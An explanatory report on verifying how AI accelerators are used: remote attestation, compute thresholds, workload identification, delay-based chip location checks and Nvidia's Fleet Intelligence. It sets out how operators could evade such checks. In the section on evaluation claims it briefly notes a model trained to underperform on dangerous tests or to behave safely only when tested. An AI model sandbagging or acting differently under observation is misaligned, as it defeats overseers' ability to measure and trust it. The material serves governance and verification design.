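# Verifying how AI chips are used without exposing the work: narrow attestation and its near-term feasibility

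## Background: accelerators, verifiers and signed reports

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Verifying the use of accelerators means checking a claim about what someone did with them, such as that a data centre served a particular model or that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation. Regulators and auditors want such checks, as do governments that might one day sign an AI agreement with a rival. The companies and states that own the chips mostly do not want outsiders to read what is on them, so researchers look for ways to check a specific claim while keeping everything else on the machines private.

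### Why chips, and why not just look inside

A government that wants to regulate advanced AI could try to control the data, the algorithms, the finished models or the hardware (often called "compute"). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for hardware. Large clusters are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre accelerator at the time, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, whereas a published algorithm is easy to copy and can't be recalled. (The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.) Inspectors can also count chips and look up their speed and memory. One company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds.

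These advantages could shrink. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that better algorithms may cut the number of chips a dangerous system needs, and that untracked or scattered chips are a separate problem. A more immediate limit is that counting chips does not show what they are doing. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data centre does not identify the models in it. The owner has to monitor its own machines and report that information.

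Inspectors could in principle read everything, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model), training code, customers' prompts and documents, and in some buildings state secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a full declaration of how a company uses its chips would contain its most valuable property, while a declaration of which chips it owns is much less useful to a competitor. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The same difference in sensitivity helps explain why a location check, which establishes only roughly where a chip is, requires less of the owner than any check on the chip's work.

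Verification also carries risks for customers. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, worry that careless designs would give governments a new surveillance tool. States face a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would demonstrate compliance also seems to make them less secure. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this tradeoff the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study, and they assume that a treaty will have to cover chips used by militaries and intelligence agencies.

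The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover runs the accelerators and makes a claim about them, and the verifier checks it. Harack and colleagues separate checks that a verifier can make alone, with satellites or spies, from checks that need the prover's help. Satellites can show that a data centre exists and roughly how fast it is growing, but they do not give other states reliable detail about the computations inside. So the prover has to take part, even though it may be lying. The verifier may be untrustworthy too. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, assumes a verifier that would steal the model weights if it could.

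### A data centre that serves one approved model

Suppose a company runs a data centre with 10,000 GPUs and tells a regulator that the centre only serves one approved model. Serving a model, also called inference, means running it after it has been trained to answer users' requests. The regulator wants to check the claim without receiving the model or reading anyone's chats. (The example adapts one from *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post from a MIRI fellowship.) Such a check relies mainly on four cryptographic tools.

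A **hash** function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. The evaluators who tested the approved model M can therefore compute its hash, H(M), and give the regulator only that string. When a machine in the data centre later loads a model, someone hashes the loaded file and the regulator compares the two strings. The parties must agree on exactly what is hashed. Gloria Z warns that a loose rule about the order of the weights, or a hash taken too early in the loading process, could let two different models share a hash without anyone breaking the hash function.

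A hash alone doesn't prove which model is running, because the operator could send the approved hash while serving another model. A **digital signature** can help show where the hash came from. The signer holds a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed this exact message. If the private key is on a computer in the operator's office, the signature shows only that the operator made the claim. If the manufacturer put the key inside the chip, out of the operator's reach, and the chip itself hashes what it loads, the regulator has evidence that doesn't rely on the operator's word. This is called remote attestation, and the hash that the device records is called a measurement. The regulator also needs a certificate from the manufacturer showing that the key belongs to a real chip of the right type, because the signature alone doesn't show where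 the key is held.

A genuine report can be out of date. The operator could load the approved model on Monday, save the signed report, switch models on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's report. To prevent this, the regulator sends a **nonce**, a fresh random number n, with every request, and the chip signs H(M) and n together. The regulator rejects any report that does not contain the number it sent with that request.

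The regulator may also want to check what the centre was serving at a past time, such as three o'clock last Tuesday, without having collected the logs. To make this possible, the operator gives the regulator a **commitment** to each log entry on the day it is recorded. The commitment is the hash H(r, m), where m is the entry (the request, model and output) and r is a secret random number. Log entries can be short and predictable, so without r the regulator could hash every likely entry until one matched. If the regulator later picks that entry, the operator reveals r and m, and the regulator recomputes the hash. An altered entry would not match, and the entries the regulator doesn't pick stay hidden.

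Cankaya's design is stricter about secrecy. The verifier receives signed hashes, while the prover keeps the plaintext. Randomly chosen entries go into a sealed evaluation environment inside the prover's facility, and that environment releases only a result in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. None of this guarantees that a log entry is true, because the hash will still match if an operator commits to a false entry and later reveals the same entry. Detecting a false entry takes other evidence, such as rerunning the recorded request to see whether the approved model gives the recorded output.

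### Self-reports, inspections and narrow attestation

Current law relies mostly on the operator's word. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical means of checking reported compute in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps used to measure AI computation), but the developer supplies the count. An American order with a similar reporting rule lasted from October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025. It showed that a government can run such a scheme, but not that the reports would be accurate if someone had a reason to falsify them.

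Full inspection is at the other end. Ansari rates visits to data centres as possible today, with long precedent in nuclear arms control. But they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring, so they are poorly suited to checking which file a machine has loaded. They also put the weights and customer data within inspectors' reach.

Narrow attestation sits between the two. It is a checkable report designed to confirm one agreed property of a chip's use and disclose nothing else. In the running example, the property would be that every model served had the approved hash, and the report would be a signed yes or no. The prover is protected largely because the report can carry so little information. Baker and colleagues observe that a test that outputs only "pass" or "fail" leaves very little room to smuggle out a model. Some information could still leak, however. Cankaya notes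 that a malicious verifier's device could trigger faults on purpose, leaking one bit each time, so the two sides would need to agree how many faults to tolerate before investigating. "Nothing else" is therefore best read as a design target that schemes meet to varying degrees.

Small versions already exist. *Attestable Audits* describes a prototype that ran standard safety benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Users could check that the model they were using had passed, and neither the model's provider nor the auditor had to trust the other with its data. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has also tried confidential evaluations of this kind in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Both cases are much easier than the 10,000-GPU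 example, because everyone knows the test is taking place and no one has to establish what the other chips in the building were doing.

### Accurate, compliant and complete

A verifier has to establish three things about any declaration, which Gloria Z calls accuracy, policy-adherence and completeness. Baker and colleagues draw much the same division from the practice of nuclear inspectors.

Accuracy means that the declared work happened as declared. The operator of the example data centre might log the approved model for a request that a different model answered, or hide other work on the same chips by overstating how much computation a job needed.

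The work also has to follow the rule, because an accurate log can record a violation. The operator may truthfully declare a model that was never approved, hoping that nobody checks. The operator might also run an approved model without the safety filters that the approval required. The hash of the weights would then match, but the operator would still be in breach.

A declaration is complete if it leaves out no use of any chip, including chips the verifier doesn't know about. If a declaration is complete and all the declared uses comply, then all uses comply. Without completeness, the verifier can conclude very little about what the operator did not do. Gloria Z gives a rough calculation for one per cent of the example data centre, which is 100 GPUs. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each, they perform 10<sup>17</sup> per second together. In 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, a little under four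 months, they reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict threshold in a draft treaty from MIRI. Real training runs would take longer because they do not keep chips at full speed. Even so, a log covering 99 per cent of the capacity could be accurate and compliant in every line and still leave room for a forbidden training run. The usual approach to this gap is compute accounting, which compares the declared work with the total the chips could have done.

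How much of this a scheme needs depends on the claim. A few good reports could support a positive claim such as "this data centre served the approved model", but the claim that it served *only* that model also covers everything else the chips might have done. Baker and colleagues say that a verifier with a narrower, positive claim can skip or simplify some of the steps. Where all the steps are necessary, a sensible cheat will target the weakest one, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at that step. Perfect signatures on the declared work therefore do not make up for weak checks on undeclared work.

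### Who might be cheating

Whether this kind of verification works depends on who the prover is. Ansari criticises policy papers for treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and sorts dishonest provers into three tiers.

The mildest adversary is a company that wants to avoid licensing costs or a reporting duty. Realistically, it would mostly attack software, for example by modifying firmware where the start-up checks are weak or rearranging jobs so that they look like something else. In principle, existing techniques such as signed firmware and keys fused into the chip can deal with these attacks.

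A well-funded criminal group whose local authorities leave it alone is harder to defend against, because it has physical access to the chips and plenty of time. Commercial tools can recover a key from tiny variations in a chip's power draw, or disturb the voltage just as the chip checks a licence. Ansari expects such a group to attack selected chips rather than whole fleets.

A state has laboratories that can open a chip and rewire its circuits, but it would struggle to do that to thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari is therefore more concerned about a backdoor introduced during design or manufacturing, which would be in every unit. Gloria Z adds a concern about the manufacturer's keys. Anyone who can certify a signing key can produce valid reports without possessing the chip, and a government may have considerable influence over the firms that do the certifying. The same signed report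 from 10,000 GPUs could therefore be good evidence about a cloud company but weak evidence about a government that controls the chip's maker.

A check on a state does not have to be unbreakable. Ansari's standard is that cheating should cost companies and criminal groups more than complying, and that a state's tampering should leave traces that inspectors can find later, as with International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. Cankaya reasons similarly about a covert adversary, who cheats only if the cheating is likely to stay secret. Such a prover does not cheat when p × C is greater than G, where p is the probability of detection, C the loss from exposure and G the expected gain from cheating. Several imperfect checks can make p high enough, because the prover has to get past all of them every time.

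Ansari and Cankaya differ on how far anyone can rely on the chip. Ansari thinks hardened chips could work even against states, provided that tampering can be detected. Cankaya assumes that a government is working with all of its domestic companies, and distrusts any processor that the relying side did not make itself, even after inspection. A domestic regulator checking a cloud company probably does not need that assumption, but two rival states probably do, at least while neither can prove that the other's chips are free of backdoors.

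## Choosing the fact to be verified

The two sides have to agree on what the report will confirm before they argue about chips, logs or inspectors, because that choice determines how much checking is necessary. Baker and colleagues describe some cases that need less checking. A cap on how many chips a state owns only requires a search for undeclared clusters, because nobody needs to know what the chips did. A rule that a company must run the model it advertises, and not a cheaper one, only requires a check that the company has declared its work accurately. A ban on some kind of training requires more, because the verifier has to establish how much of the chips' capacity went into training and then examine that part closely.

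Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier could confirm the claim "fewer than X FLOP" with certainty and still fail to achieve the policy goal, since X FLOP may be enough to produce a harmful capability. The choice of claim should therefore take into account how a prover could satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose, as well as what must be measured and what a successful report reveals.

### Six candidate claims

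The most familiar claim is that a developer trained a model with less than X FLOP. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which could count these operations, among other things. The count has to cover every chip that influenced the final weights, but a simple running total can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back. The true total is 3,000, but if the chips passed along a single number, A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same proposal, each chip instead passes along a separate count for every chip that contributed. A chip that receives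 two counts for the same source keeps the higher one, and the total is the sum of the counts kept. The list would take about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

A report of "below X" reveals only which side of the threshold X the model is on. X should stay fixed, though, because a verifier who could ask about one threshold after another would soon work out the exact figure.

The simplest way around the limit is to present one large run as several small ones. The developer trains up to the limit, stops, and feeds the unfinished weights into a "new" run as outside data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests recording a hash of all incoming data and either having an auditor confirm its origin or making the developer wait before using it. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and a three-month wait, it estimates that reaching 10<sup>27</sup> would take ten restarts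 and at least 30 months. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four other techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, enlarging a trained model, and spending extra computation at inference. A count that included all the computation used to train each component, starting from its random initial weights, could deal with the first three if the components came with trustworthy counts of their own. It would miss extra inference, which adds no training computation.

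An agreement might instead let data centres run models but not train them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites a treaty proposal that would restrict training above certain thresholds and allow inference. The verifier needs signals that differ between training and inference. O'Gara and colleagues mention the number of accelerators, steady use of the chips near their top speed, and the pattern of communication between them. Even a correct result reveals when an operator is training, and a series of results reveals how it divides its chips between new models and existing customers. The operator can also disguise training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests four ways to do this, including slowing the training run down and mixing in decoy inference.

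Inference can also be part of training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how a developer could give a model a large amount of inference computation, train a new model to imitate the improved answers, and repeat. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, from games in which the current model guided a long search for each move. The operator of a data centre that only generated such examples could truthfully report "inference" while doing much of the computation needed to produce a new model. Ansari doubts that the distinction between inference and training will remain a reliable boundary for governance.

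For the data centre that serves one approved model, the measurement should cover the hash of the loaded weights and evidence that those weights produced the outputs customers received. A verifier who sees the hash can tell when the operator changes models and whether two sites run the same one, so reporting only that the model is on the approved list reveals less. The operator could keep the approved weights but change the scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. Cankaya's sample rules therefore require developers to report scaffolding as well as models. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is an approved model doing forbidden work, such as running a covert influence campaign.

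Verifying a claim about a named evaluation, such as "model M scored below 20 per cent on this test of weapons knowledge", requires hashes of the model, the questions and the marking program. It also requires the settings, because a model may fail a task with a small inference budget but succeed with a large one. Petrie and colleagues think their device could hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer, so that each learns only the result. A developer could still train the model to underperform on dangerous tasks or to behave safely only during tests, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult open problem. Even so, a verified claim would provide more evidence than companies' current evaluation reports, which Ansari classes as descriptions without independent or cryptographic proof.

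A rule might also ban some training data, such as certain biological sequences. Comparing hashes with a list of banned files would not work, because a trivial edit changes a file's hash. A program has to examine the contents, or the developer has to show that all the data came from datasets an auditor has already examined. The second method reveals to the auditor which datasets the developer used, and many developers would rather keep that secret. Checking is also difficult in practice because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, only some of the chips in a large run handle the input data. A developer could evade the rule by having another model paraphrase the banned material, or by adding the material in a brief later run. Baker and colleagues say their methods could check a rule about 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data but not necessarily one about all of it, because breaking the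 stricter rule takes very little computation.

The last candidate is the size and wiring of the cluster, whatever work it runs. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In a fixed set, chips communicate at high speed only within a group that the manufacturer or installer defined in advance. An adjustable cap limits how many other chips each chip can communicate with, and only an authority can raise it. In both versions, the report reveals the number of chips and how they connect but nothing about models or customers, which makes it almost as undemanding as a location check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes bandwidth limits as a promising way to allow inference while blocking large training runs, and as harder to fake than other simple chip measures, though with numerous drawbacks. One weakness is that separate clusters can each train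 a copy of the same model on different data and exchange averaged updates. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could carry those updates between clusters, and that training methods that need less bandwidth keep improving.

| Claim | What someone must measure | What a correct report still reveals | How to comply and defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute below X | Operations by every chip that influenced the weights, plus earlier work that entered as data | Which side of X the model is on | Split one run into several, or strengthen a smaller model with extra inference |
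| Training or inference | Patterns of chip activity and communication | When the operator trains, and with what share of its chips | Use permitted inference to generate training data |
| Model served | Hash of the loaded weights, linked to the outputs | Whether the model is approved and, if the hash is visible, when it changes | Keep the weights but change the scaffolding or the use |
| Evaluation result | Hashes of model, questions and marking program, plus the settings | A pass or a score | Train the model to underperform, or test it on a small inference budget |
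| Excluded training data | Contents or origin of all the training data | Possibly which datasets the developer used | Paraphrase the banned material, or add it in a small later run |
| Cluster size and wiring | Identity of connected chips and bandwidth in and out | Number of chips and how they connect | Train across several clusters over slow links |

### From "no dangerous training" to a yes or no

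Suppose a regulator wants "no dangerous training" at the data centre with 10,000 GPUs. No instrument measures danger, so the regulator uses the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit from MIRI's draft treaty as a proxy. The first version of the claim to be verified might be "The data centre did less than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training this quarter."

That limit is too low to apply to a whole building. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each, the GPUs together reach 10<sup>24</sup> in about 28 hours, and in a 90-day quarter they could perform almost 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A company that fine-tuned dozens of small models could pass the limit even if no single model came near it, so the limit should apply to each model separately.

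The time window creates a different problem. A run that used 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in March and the same again in April would pass in both quarters. The count for each model therefore has to include work from before the window, and for the same reason work on other chips and the generation of training data. With a list L of chip serial numbers, the statement becomes:

> For every set of model weights that any chip on list L changed between 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2027 and 00:00 UTC on 1 April 2027, the total computation that had contributed to those weights, on any chip and at any date, including generating training data, was at most 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

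The report answers yes or no and includes the regulator's nonce. If a chip on the list has a gap in its record, the answer must be no unless there is evidence that the chip was idle. Otherwise the operator could switch off the counter during a forbidden run.

Even this wording leaves regulators to decide how to treat fine-tuning. If the operator downloads a model that took more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and fine-tunes it for an afternoon, the answer is no, although the operator did hardly any training. Some regulators would want that result, while others would add an exemption and have to define how much fine-tuning it covers. A "yes" also doesn't cover chips that are not on the list, or show whether a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is safe.

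### Totals or a record of every workload

Petrie and colleagues treat "less than X total FLOP" as a useful claim partly because a chip can check it automatically. The claim is also precise and doesn't reveal the exact total. Nobody can yet define "safe" well enough for a device to test it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states could use compute limits to promise each other not to build more capable models during a period of high risk.

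Cankaya expects totals to be inadequate against covert development or deployment. The paper's sample rules require developers to keep a model's written reasoning readable, report models during and after training, deploy only approved systems, and prevent a list of forbidden uses. A verifier could learn little about compliance with these rules from a model's total training FLOP or a data centre's split between training and inference. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that uniquely identifies every forward pass (each time a model processes an input), because the verifier could then check almost any rule against the record.

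Cankaya is right about those rules. Two data centres could report identical compute totals while one served an approved model and the other a forbidden one. But where the rule is a compute limit, as in the statement above, a reliable total is enough to check compliance, and a record of every customer request would be excessive.

In practice the two designs have much in common. A trustworthy total requires a detailed record of which chip contributed to which result, and Petrie and colleagues' device would add up that record and release only the conclusion. Cankaya's system also keeps the details private unless a check fails. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to keep a record detailed enough to answer questions that nobody has asked yet. Cankaya sees a large benefit in keeping one, because rules change and because a cheat would have to fool future analysis software as well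 as today's.

A record that could be used to answer any question also requires more of the prover, who must keep customers' prompts and outputs or be able to regenerate them. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of inference. They are more concerned about leaks, and they note that some AI companies offer customers a service that retains no data. Verification based on such a record also stays narrow only as long as both sides keep to the questions they agreed on. Cankaya asks whether the requirement is "trying too much". It probably is for a domestic reporting threshold, but it is hard to see how anything less would suffice for a treaty about which models may run and what they may do.

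### How inference weakens a training threshold

The strongest argument against relying on training totals is inference scaling, in which a model gets better answers by using more computation on each task. Ord's rule of thumb is that each order of magnitude of extra inference is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of extra pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with about 10<sup>26.8</sup>. The studies behind the rule support anything from 0.5 to 1, so the equivalent could be as low as 10<sup>26</sup> or as high as 10<sup>28</sup>. Even at the low end, a model could comply with a limit on training compute and still perform like one trained far above it.

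Ord cautions that many methods of using extra inference stop helping after a certain point, and that getting past it takes research. The gains are also largest on problems that have checkable answers or involve many steps. But OpenAI had already demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model, and Ord expected further progress to be quick. A cheat may need the extra computation for only a few important tasks, which a modest number of chips could handle.

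Regulators could add inference to the training threshold, but whether a model crossed it would then depend on how someone used the model. Ord considers a compromise that covers models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, plus those above 10<sup>24</sup> whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This rule is more complicated, and the parties would have to agree on which models qualify. Ansari's *Beyond Training* reports that the EU, British and now-revoked American threshold schemes all leave out inference, and recommends keeping training thresholds as a first screen. Some of the data for an inference rule already exists. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon count the tokens, or fragments of text, that each request uses, though these are the companies' own records.

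X also goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and examines what happens as X falls. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the monitoring of known chips to keep working fairly well, because it works chip by chip, but to cost more as it covers more actors. Finding hidden facilities becomes intractable much sooner. An agreement that relies on a threshold claim therefore needs a procedure for lowering X and a decision about how far X can fall before hidden chips matter more than declared ones.

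## Checking only where a chip is

Export controls have created demand for verifying a simpler claim than any of these, that a chip is not in a country its owner is barred from sending it to. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but the authorities believe billions of dollars' worth have reached Chinese buyers through intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

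GPS is a poor way to locate chips because it works badly inside a data centre and is easy to fake. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, surveyed other ways to do it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites researchers who built a working GPS attack for about $200, and another who fooled a check based on nearby networks for less than $120. IAPS preferred to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message, because physics limits how fast the answer can arrive.

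### From a delay to a distance

The verifier first sets up landmarks, which are ordinary servers at known locations. A check then has four steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with the private key that the manufacturer put inside it, and returns the answer.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the answer arrives, and confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and covers that nonce.
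4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in fibre-optic cable cover about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond, which is roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to travel both ways, so a round trip of t milliseconds gives a maximum distance of

d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres.

Suppose the company with 10,000 GPUs tells the regulator that its GPUs are in Singapore, and a landmark in the city gets a valid answer from one of them after 3 milliseconds. That chip is within 300 km of the landmark. If someone had moved it to Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, the round trip would have taken at least 26 milliseconds. The answer rules out Hong Kong but doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore, because the 300 km circle also includes part of Malaysia and several Indonesian islands. The calculation assumes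 the chip signs its answer instantly. Each millisecond it spends signing adds 100 km to the circle, so a useful check needs a quick signature.

An operator can make the chip look farther away by delaying its answer. Making it look nearer is much harder, because the chip would have to sign a number that the landmark has not sent yet. Routing the traffic through a relay in Singapore doesn't help. The relay lacks the chip's key, so it would have to forward the number to Hong Kong and wait for the reply.

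This reasoning fails if somebody copies the key out of the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to remove this weakness by recognising the physical chip instead of relying on the key. The reasoning also fails if somebody takes over a landmark and reports false times. IAPS cites an experiment in which control of a third of the landmarks moved a device's apparent position by about 700 km. If one fast answer is enough to clear a chip, a single compromised landmark in the right place could clear it falsely, so a cautious verifier would want fast answers from at least two.

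Added delay is a bigger problem when the verifier has to work out a chip's location from scratch. The usual method is to draw a circle around each of several landmarks and find where the circles overlap. With excellent landmark coverage, the best algorithms have a median error of less than 10 km. But an operator who delays some answers more than others can shift the overlap. In one study that IAPS cites, such attacks moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. IAPS therefore treats anti-smuggling checks as a separate, easier problem. For these, the verifier only has to establish whether the chip is close enough to a landmark to be outside the forbidden area, and a chip that answers too slowly fails.

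### Setting the time limit

IAPS illustrates the anti-smuggling check with real network measurements and a landmark in Osaka. A signal's round trip between the landmark and a data centre in Tokyo takes 9.33 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 km of the landmark and makes a location in China implausible. From Shanghai, the round trip takes 48.48 milliseconds, so the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 km. That area includes much of China, so the regulator would investigate.

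A verifier should base the time limit on the distance to the forbidden area, however slow the usual traffic is. A limit of 40 milliseconds would be too loose, even though the round trip to Shanghai usually takes 48. Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka, and much of the delay comes from the indirect routes and congestion of the ordinary internet. A smuggler could rent a direct private line over unused cable, known as dark fibre, and cut the round trip to about 14 milliseconds. IAPS estimates that such a line costs between $100 and $1,500 per mile per month, which anyone running a large cluster could afford. With a limit of 13 milliseconds, the chip in Tokyo would still pass at 9 milliseconds, and the one in Shanghai would fail even on a private line.

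A radio or laser link could be faster than fibre, since its signal travels at close to 300,000 km a second. In theory this would cut the round trip from Shanghai to about 9 milliseconds, slightly less than a chip that really is in Tokyo needs. IAPS doubts that such a link is practical, partly because converting the signal from fibre to radio and back takes time. A verifier can still allow for one by using the higher speed in the formula, but the circle around Osaka then grows to a radius of 1,400 km for the Tokyo chip, which is just enough to reach Shanghai. After experimenting with real measurements, IAPS thought that this stricter version might fail to clear correctly declared chips in more than half of cases.

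Even at the fibre speed, detours will cause some false alarms. IAPS describes a packet from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km instead of 7,500 because it went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, almost the same as between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times farther away. For a round trip of 356 milliseconds, the formula gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the measurement doesn't rule out any location.

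How often this matters depends on how close the border is. The island of Hainan, the nearest likely site in China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A limit of just under 20 milliseconds would exclude it, and an honest chip in Singapore that usually answers in 3 milliseconds could still pass if its signal took a long detour. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so the limit there is 1 millisecond, with hardly any room for an honest delay. IAPS suggests connecting landmarks directly to data-centre networks, with as few routers in between as possible. Repeating the check also helps, because every valid answer sets an upper limit on the distance and the verifier can keep the fastest one.

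A failed check is still only a reason to look more closely. IAPS's later guide, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes using delay checks to detect anomalies first, then following up with video calls or site visits. Video calls are weaker evidence than site visits because an operator could stage them or generate them with AI. The guide also notes that delay checks have limited value while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is a serious gap when the aim is to stop smuggling.

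### What it would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that at most several dozen landmarks would cover the whole world, and that the system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The chips would probably need only new software.

This is an early figure, and IAPS calls the server costs behind it extremely tentative. It estimates $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each landmark, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year. At those rates, 36 landmarks would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years, and 50 landmarks could cost nearly $1.8 million over five. Neither total includes the salaries of people who investigate failures, which could easily exceed the server costs. Both totals are still small next to the price of the chips, since $1.8 million would buy only about 60 GPUs at roughly $30,000 each.

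Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have since compared the two methods they consider best, signal delay and physical inspection. They found signal delay more cost-effective and concluded that the best system would probably combine it with a small number of inspections. This combination makes sense given the weaknesses described above, because delay checks are cheap enough to repeat on every connected chip, and an inspector can look into a slow response or open a crate in a warehouse.

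### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The nearest thing to a large deployment is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia (2026) made generally available in May 2026. Nvidia presents it mainly as a way to find faulty, overheating or idle GPUs. The operator installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server and sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia's documentation, the readings include each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and errors, along with the server's processor, disk and network use. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can audit it. Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot switch a GPU off.

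An Nvidia official explained the location feature to reporters before its release. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the feature estimates a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese article based on reporting by The Register, adds that every Nvidia data-centre GPU gets a digital certificate during manufacture. The system uses this certificate to sign the readings, including the network delay, before sending them to Nvidia.

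This is close to the IAPS design, but the public descriptions omit which machine measures the delay. If Nvidia's server times the answer, the operator can only make the chip look farther away. If the operator's server measures the delay and sends the number to the chip for signing, the chip could put a genuine signature on a false number. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not specified how it will verify locations during audits. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* has the operator assign machines to the dashboard's "compute zones", so a zone called "Singapore" is the operator's claim about where its machines are.

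The signed evidence also doesn't cover every generation of chip. According to Nvidia's installation notes, attestation in Fleet Intelligence is available only on Blackwell and newer GPUs. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, can use the service only without attestation. Yet the smuggled chips found so far include many older ones. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia GPUs along smuggling routes in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. They were A100s, H100s and chips of the AD102 series, all of which are older than Blackwell. Attestation is also unavailable on machines in confidential-computing mode, the setting that hides a workload from the machine's operator, according to the same notes. An operator therefore can't use this version to prove a chip's location while hiding the work.

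For most of its first year Fleet Intelligence was voluntary, and Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling because operators could decline to install it. That began to change in November 2026. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

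Nvidia's announcement gave no start date, according to TecnoAndroid, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no enforcement procedure or penalty for refusing. Congress may eventually fill some of these gaps with the Chip Security Act. The bill would make the Commerce Department require location checks on exported chips, and a House committee passed it in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026).

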